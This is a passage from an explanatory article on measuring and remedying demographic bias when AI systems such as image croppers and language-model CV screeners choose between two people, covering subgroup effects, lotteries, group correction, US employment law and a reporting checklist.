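| Black woman, white woman | 30% | 40% |
| Black woman, white man | 50% | 40% |
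| Black woman, Black man | 30% | 40% |
| Black man, white woman | 50% | 50% |
| Black man, white man | 70% | 50% |
| White woman, white man | 70% | 50% |
| **Black person, white person (all pairs)** | 50% | 45% |
| **Woman, man (all pairs)** | 50% | 45% |

With crossed preferences, the ratios for race and gender are both exactly 1, but the ratio for Black women against white women is 0.43. White men are chosen as rarely as Black women.

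The second system is more worrying because it passes without two preferences canceling out. Black women lose 60% of their pairs with every other group, a ratio of 0.67. But only half of the Black-white pairs and half of the woman-man pairs include a Black woman, so the penalty is smaller on average across each set. The ratios for race and gender are both 0.82, and the system passes at a slack of 0.2.

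Some language models treat combinations of race and gender differently. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a GPT model scoring about 361,000 fictitious CVs gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, so a comparison by race alone would partly hide the penalty for Black men. In Webster's audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a human resources CV 14.9 points lower with a white man's name than with no name, and 3 to 6 points lower with names from the other five combinations.

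But subgroup effects don't always appear. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in job ads. When the ads used subtly exclusionary language, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, but Black women and Black men gave nearly the same ratings, 6.80 and 6.78 out of 10. Gender didn't measurably change the effect of race. The racial gap also depended on the ad's wording, so a tester who used only one ad could have missed it.

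Foulds and Pan respond by treating each combination of attributes as a group and testing it. That works well for race and gender, where there are only six pairings, but five attributes with two values each produce 32 groups and 496 pairings. Detecting a ratio of 0.8 takes about 630 pairs for each pairing of groups, so the tester would need about 312,000 pairs, before any correction for multiple tests. A company might be able to invent that many CVs, but it would struggle to find enough real photos of people in every group.

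A tester can instead search for the groups that do worst. Kearns and colleagues prove that no efficient method can be expected to find them in every case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often work in practice. For forced choices, the tester could train a second model to predict which person the system picks from the two people's protected attributes alone. If this model predicts better than chance on new pairs, the system favors some combination of attributes, and the tester can check which attributes drive the predictions.

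The search for subgroups that are treated unfairly needs limits, because no imperfect system can be fair to every conceivable subgroup. Kearns and colleagues note that one could always accuse a classifier of being unfair to the set of people it misjudged. In a forced choice, the people who lost always form a group with an inclusion rate of zero. The tester therefore has to define groups by characteristics that matter independently of the result, and check any suspicious pattern on new data.

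Sometimes the tester lacks the data to identify the subgroup. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give an example from online advertising, where a seller of household goods outbids a recruiter to show ads to new mothers. When the recruiter notices that its job ads reach too few women, it bids more for women in general. It then reaches more women without children but still loses the mothers to the other advertiser. The totals for men and women can become equal while mothers still see few job ads, and the recruiter may be forbidden to record who is a parent. Testers who write their own CVs can check how parents are treated by adding parental leave to some of them.

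### When the system chooses among more than two

Parity in pairs doesn't guarantee parity in a larger competition. Suppose scores in groups a and b are normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in group a and 1.2 in group b. If one person comes from each group, each has a 50% chance of scoring higher. But group b has more people at both extremes, so as the cutoff for selection rises above 0, group b's selection rate increases relative to group a's.

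| Score needed | Share of a selected | Share of b selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 20.2% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.621% | 0.22 |

An employer who interviews only people scoring above 2 would therefore select members of group a at less than half the rate of group b, even though the system has a perfect inclusion ratio in pairs.

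The effect appears even in small pools. With two candidates from each group, the top scorer comes from group a in 46.7% of cases, a ratio of 0.88 to the other group's rate. Running the contest as a knockout of forced choices doesn't remove the effect, because the highest scorer wins every comparison. A test on random pairs measures only the first round, because the candidates left in later rounds are no longer typical of their groups.

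The mistake is to test a system on pairs and then use it to draw up a shortlist. A ratio of selection rates at the real cutoff would reveal the gap, so this isn't an argument against demographic parity.

The target also changes, because equal rates on a shortlist usually don't mean equal numbers. Dwork and Ilvento show that reserving half the places for a small group can give equally able people different chances. Suppose 5 people from one group and 25 from another apply for 10 places, and the groups have the same mix of ability, so each person in the smaller group has five exact equals in the larger one. If half the places must go to the smaller group, all 5 of its members get in, but only 5 of the other 25 do. A member of the smaller group is certain of a place, while at least one equally able person has a chance of 1 in 5 or less. Demographic parity would require the same rate for both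 groups, about one in three.

### What inclusion means in context

Yee and colleagues argue that even a cropper with perfect parity could cause representational harm, which they define as harm from a depiction that reinforces a group's subordination. Under-representation is one kind, which an inclusion ratio can help reveal. Stereotyping and denigration are other kinds, and they depend on what the picture shows.

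The main example is a photo of a darker-skinned person and a lighter-skinned person. Cropping out one of them means something different if the two are software engineers than if they are criminals. Suppose a cropper handles 50 photos of engineers and 50 of crime suspects, each with one Black person and one white person. It keeps the Black person in 10 of the engineering photos and 40 of the crime photos. The overall ratio of Black to white people kept is exactly 1, although the previews mostly show white engineers and Black suspects.

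A tester could catch this by calculating a separate ratio for each kind of photo, which would be 0.25 in both cases, in opposite directions. But Yee and colleagues also draw on Judith Butler's argument that racism shapes what people see in an image. Butler's example was the video of police beating Rodney King, a Black man, which selective editing and the jurors' prejudices turned into evidence against him. If viewers already associate Black men with crime, even an equal split of the suspect photos may harm Black people more than white people, and dividing the photos further would not solve that.

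Being shown isn't always a benefit, either. Yee and colleagues point out that facial recognition has been less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men, while authorities have used it heavily to watch communities of color. Foulds and Pan recount that a search for "three black teenagers" returned mugshots, while the same search for white teenagers returned wholesome pictures. Both groups appeared, so counting appearances would not have revealed the difference.

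An exclusion can also harm one group more than another because, as Yee and colleagues observe, removing a positive image hurts more when a group has few others. Suppose a website has 200 pictures of people from group a and 5,000 from group b, and its cropper removes 50 from each. Group a loses a quarter of its pictures and group b loses 1%. This is an objection to parity as a target, since a site owner who wanted to limit the damage would have a reason to keep the person from group a more than half the time. The tester could still use the ratio to measure what the cropper does, but would no longer treat 1 as the ideal.

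### The limits of group labels

The test also depends on sorting people into groups. In the Twitter audit, Yee and colleagues used only male and female labels because they found too few people with other gender identities. If someone had more than one recorded ethnicity, the researchers picked one at random. They acknowledge that such labels can be disrespectful to mixed-race and non-binary people, and that using them risks making social categories look natural. A pass for four groups therefore does not show how the system treats people who don't fit any of them.

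Names have a related weakness. Webster notes that a name can suggest social class, region and when a family immigrated, as well as race. For instance, names common among highly educated Black mothers seem less distinctively Black to readers than names common among less educated ones. A tester who uses only names from the first group could therefore get a pass that wouldn't hold for names from the second.

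It is better to describe the result in terms of the cue, such as a name or a face, than to drop the race labels. Dropping them wouldn't make the system fairer, because a model can respond to a name or a face whether or not anyone records the person's race. The evidence supports the claim that "the model showed no large preference between these two sets of names", which is narrower than "the model treats Black and white applicants equally".

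### Whether a machine should choose at all

Yee and colleagues object more fundamentally that judging a cropper by its inclusion rates takes automatic cropping for granted. Saliency cropping assumes that every photo has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, and that a model can predict it from where people look. They compare this to looking for the optimal color for a painting. The person who posts a photo may have a reason to show a particular friend, and a cropper that treats both groups equally can still override that choice half the time.

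Reaching a ratio of 1 doesn't make a system that chooses victims acceptable. Foulds and Pan discuss an extreme example, a satire in which an algorithm selects old people to be "mulched" into food and picks white men too often. Its makers fix the disparity by mulching more women, transgender people and non-binary people. In a forced choice, by contrast, exactly one person in each pair is selected, so moving toward parity can change who the victims are but can't add more.

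This counts against treating a pass as permission to use the system. It is a weaker objection to measuring parity, since a bad ratio can also give the owner a reason to stop using a model to choose. How much the objection matters depends on whether anyone has to choose. A website can often show the whole photo or let the person posting it decide. A hospital with one kidney and two patients has to exclude one of them, and doctors' choices without a model can be unequal too.

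## Responding to a failed test

A failed test shows that a system favors one group, but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If a model's choice changes when a tester swaps two names, its owner can hide the names. If an image-cropping system favors bright photos, there may be no input to hide, and its owner has to change how it chooses. Remedies range from changing only the system's input to no longer using it to make the choice.

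### Removing the cue

An employer can replace applicants' names with neutral labels, which takes almost no effort and should bring the ratio to 1 if the names alone caused the gap. But the labels can introduce their own bias. In Rozado's test, 12 of the 22 models significantly favored "Candidate A" and two favored "Candidate B", and every model reached parity only when he alternated the labels between the sexes.

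That result was almost guaranteed, because the CVs contained no gender cues and only Rozado's files recorded which applicants were women. Real CVs are harder to mask, because men and women may describe their experience differently or mention a women's college or a fraternity. An employer can delete more of these clues but may also remove evidence of merit, such as the leadership an applicant showed by running a women's engineering society.

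The employer should also randomize the order of the applicants in each pair. If it lists them in order of arrival and men come first in 80% of the pairs, a preference for the first-listed applicant as strong as the one Rozado found would by itself give men 58% of the places. Women's selection rate would then be 0.72 times men's.

Hiding the cue doesn't work for faces, because the face is part of the picture that the software has to crop. If an engineer blanked out the faces before scoring the photo, the software would choose by clothing and background, which are no better reasons for including someone. If nothing about the two people should affect the choice, choosing at random is simpler.

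### Drawing by score

A weighted draw replaces argmax selection by giving each person a chance in proportion to their score. If the scores are s_a and s_b, the chance for the person from group a is

s_a / (s_a + s_b)

Suppose the person from a scores 0.49 and the person from b scores 0.51 in every pair. Always choosing the higher scorer selects the person from b every time, so the ratio is 0. A weighted draw selects the person from a in about 49% of the pairs, so the ratio is 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, which passes even at a slack of 0.05.

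The draw helps so much here only because the lead is small. With scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the ratio would be 0.25. The lead also affects how much accuracy the draw loses compared with argmax selection. If a score of p is the true chance that someone has the stronger claim, a weighted draw chooses correctly with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.51, the draw is correct 50.02% of the time and argmax 51%. When p is 0.9, the rates are 82% and 90%.

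Language models have a similar control in their temperature setting. If a model names an applicant in a single step and its ratio for a pair is r at a temperature of 1, the ratio at temperature T is

r^(1/T)

A ratio of 0.5 would therefore fall to 0.25 at a temperature of 0.5 and rise to 0.71 at a temperature of 2. But raising the temperature to 2 would also cut a clearly better applicant's chance of being chosen from 95% to 81%. Rozado varied the temperature between 0 and 1 and found no statistically significant link between temperature and the share of women chosen.

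Yee and colleagues suggest that croppers use a weighted draw from every point in the image. They warn that the same photo could then get very different previews, and that the crop would sometimes land on something unimportant. An engineer could avoid unimportant crops by drawing only between the two people. Drawing once per photo and keeping the result would make the previews consistent, but then everyone who saw a popular photo would see the same person, which brings back argmax bias. In hiring, a recruiter could repeat the draw until the preferred name came up, so the employer should allow one draw and record it.

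A system can also keep argmax selection when one score is clearly higher and toss a coin when the scores are close. In the earlier example, group b's scores were 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. Suppose the system tosses a coin whenever two scores are within half a standard deviation. On closely matched pairs, where the scores have a correlation of 0.99, the ratio rises from 0.09 to 0.97. On random pairs, it rises only from 0.80 to 0.81, because nearly all of the gap comes from pairs whose scores are further apart. The coin toss therefore protects applicants who are nearly equal but can't correct a system that scores a whole group too low.

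### The case for lotteries

Some philosophers think a lottery is fair in its own right, not just a way to repair a ratio. The best-known defense is John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness", which Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Broome defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good because the decision-maker owes it to them, and he holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair choice is to give it to neither, but that would waste the kidney. A lottery gives them unequal outcomes but equal chances, so it is less fair than withholding the kidney but fairer than picking one patient. The benefit of using the kidney is large enough that the doctor should accept the remaining unfairness and hold the lottery.

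When claims are unequal, Broome would give the person with the stronger claim a better chance. He finds it implausible that two equal claims should get equal chances but a slightly weaker claim should get none. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to two kidney patients with survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49. A system that always picks the patient with the higher estimate gives the other no chance, even though the difference may be smaller than the error in the estimates.

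They also see lotteries as a remedy for repeated rejection by a shared model. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools. Suppose two equally strong applicants compete for jobs at five employers whose shared model always makes the same choice. One of them loses all five times. If each employer tossed its own coin, each applicant would have about a 3% chance of losing all five.

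Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can have terrible results. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a little finger, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the second person gets it seems wrong. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery in such a case, because outcomes and chances both count toward fairness, and neglecting a much stronger claim is worse than giving a very weak one no chance. Jain and colleagues reach a similar compromise by giving some places to the strongest claimants and holding a lottery only among those near the cutoff.

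Peter Stone and Tim Henning doubt that a chance can substitute for the good itself, since the loser still doesn't get a kidney. Piller thinks this misreads Broome, whose argument assumes only that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, not that a chance compensates the loser.

Another objection is that nobody can measure claims precisely enough to set the weights. Jain and colleagues answer that every method of allocation depends on uncertain estimates. Their reply is only partly convincing, because choosing the higher score requires only a ranking, while a weighted draw also requires knowing how much stronger one claim is. An even coin toss between people with nearly equal claims needs less precision than a weighted draw.

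The loss of accuracy from a limited lottery can be small. Jain and colleagues used Swiss unemployment records to simulate giving help to a quarter of job seekers. When their models chose the people with the highest predicted risk, only 63.3% of those chosen turned out to be long-term unemployed. Giving half the places to the highest-risk people and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cutoff lowered that figure by about 0.8 percentage points. A loss this small is plausible in a large pool with many close cases, but the loss would be larger in a lottery between two people with very different claims.

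They also propose weights that reflect the model's uncertainty. They trained 11 models, each on a different half of the data. Anyone whom all 11 models selected got a place, and the others got chances based on how many models selected them. For one type of model, this method lost 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for an equally extensive lottery near the cutoff. In a forced choice, an applicant whom 7 of the 11 models selected could get a 7-in-11 chance. This wouldn't help if all 11 models had the same bias.

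### Correcting by group

An owner can reach parity directly by using group membership in the decision. The owner could set a quota that requires the system to choose each group in half of the cross-group pairs, or add points to one group's scores. In the example where group b leads by 0.2 standard deviations, adding that amount to every score in group a would bring the ratio to 1 on random pairs.

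Each correction takes a place away from someone because of their group. Exact parity for Rozado's models would require overturning 69 of every 1,000 choices, but passing at a slack of 0.2 would require only 14. As with any biased measure, the owner usually can't tell which choices to overturn unless the bias affects a whole group by about the same amount. A cropper's owner would also have to classify the people in users' photos by race, which is error-prone and offensive to many of them.

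Correcting by group is legally risky in American employment. Title VII, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The statute also covers any employment practice in which one of those characteristics was "a motivating factor", alongside other reasons or not. The risk therefore remains even if a language model's choice isn't a test.

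The New Haven firefighters' case shows that a low ratio of pass rates does not by itself justify discarding a test's results. On the exam for captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that this was enough to begin a disparate-impact case. But it held, by five votes to four, that the city could not discard the results because of race without a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable, and that the ratio alone did not provide that basis.

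The Court refused to let employers act on a good-faith fear of being sued, because they might then discard lawful tests at the first sign of a gap. It also refused to make them wait until they had broken the law, because that would discourage voluntary compliance.

Employers have more freedom before the test. The Court said that Title VII lets them consider how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. By that reasoning, hiding names from the start is legally safer than overturning choices after seeing who won. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter and considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that hid names to stop them from affecting decisions would therefore do well to record that reason. Support for voluntary correction is also shrinking. Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative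 Action Guidance* reports that the agency has withdrawn several decades-old documents on voluntary affirmative action plans.

### Avoiding the forced choice

The surest way to stop a system from choosing unfairly between two people is to remove the choice. Yee and colleagues compare six ways to display a photo. The table shows how they rate the risk that each will turn small differences in score into unequal treatment when several parts of a photo are about equally prominent.

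| Method | Who decides | Risk | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the highest score | System | High | Small leads can become systematic gaps |
| Draw a point, weighted by score | System, by chance | Reduced | Previews are unpredictable |
| Average the high-scoring points | System | Reduced | The crop may land between the two people |
| Offer the user a few points | System and user | Greatly reduced | None of the points may suit the user |
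| Let the user pick any point | User | None | The user has to do more work |
| Don't crop, or add padding | Nobody | None | Very long or wide photos become tiny |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and Yee and colleagues recommend studies with real users. A rating of "none" also doesn't guarantee parity. If users pick the point, they may favor one group, and the inclusion ratio would then measure the users' preferences instead of the software's behavior. Showing the whole photo is the only option that guarantees a ratio of 1, because both people then have an inclusion rate of 100%.

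The software could also combine methods, cropping most photos automatically but asking the user to confirm the crop when the highest-scoring points are far apart. Users would then do extra work mainly for photos that involve a forced choice.

Twitter mostly stopped cropping photos. In March 2021, it began testing the full display of photos with standard proportions in its phone apps, and by May it had extended this to everyone who used them. It also added an accurate preview of how a photo would look once posted. These changes gave up some of the convenience of saliency cropping, which Twitter had introduced to keep photos a consistent size and let people see more posts at a glance. The company concluded that how to crop a photo is a decision "best made by people". Adjusting the model to reach parity would not have removed the company's concern about representational harm.

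An employer can avoid some forced choices. A recruiter can ask a model to summarize two finalists' applications instead of naming the better one, and can then interview both people. This takes more time, and a person eventually has to choose. Jain and colleagues warn against treating human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because people's biases often concentrate bad outcomes on the same marginalized groups.

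### When someone has to lose out

Only one person can get the job or the organ, so the decision-maker still has to choose. They should first compare the two claims with irrelevant cues hidden. If one claim is clearly stronger, as when one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 1% chance, they should choose the person with the stronger claim. If the claims are too close to separate, a coin toss is better than letting the system pick.

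How close is too close depends on how accurate the estimates are. If a hospital's survival estimates are often wrong by five percentage points, a two-point lead is a poor reason to give one patient every chance and the other none. Lotteries like this are practical. Healthcare providers have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments, and some medical schools have used them to admit students.

This procedure won't produce parity if one group has the stronger claim more often. The decision-maker should then report and explain the unequal ratio rather than overturn sound decisions to bring it closer to parity.

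### Reporting the result

After applying a remedy, the tester should repeat the test with new pairs and the same slack, because closing one gap can open another, as happened with Rozado's first set of neutral labels. A report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and check the verdict. The checklist below uses Rozado's main experiment as an example, with a slack of 0.2 for illustration because he didn't set one.

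| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | The groups compared and the cue that signaled them | Men and women, signaled by first names |
| Pairs | Their number and source, how they were matched and ordered, and any discarded answers | 700 pairs of synthetic CVs for the same profession, each run twice with the names swapped, on 22 models; about 0.4% of answers discarded |
| Rates | Each group's inclusion rate | Men 43.1%, women 56.9% |
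| Ratio | The lower rate divided by the higher | 0.76 |
| Slack | The value, the reason for it and the verdict | 0.2, from the four-fifths rule; fails |
| Margin | The 95% interval and the population it covers | 0.74 to 0.78, for these job descriptions |
| Remedy | What changed and the result of the new test | Neutral labels alternated between the sexes; parity |
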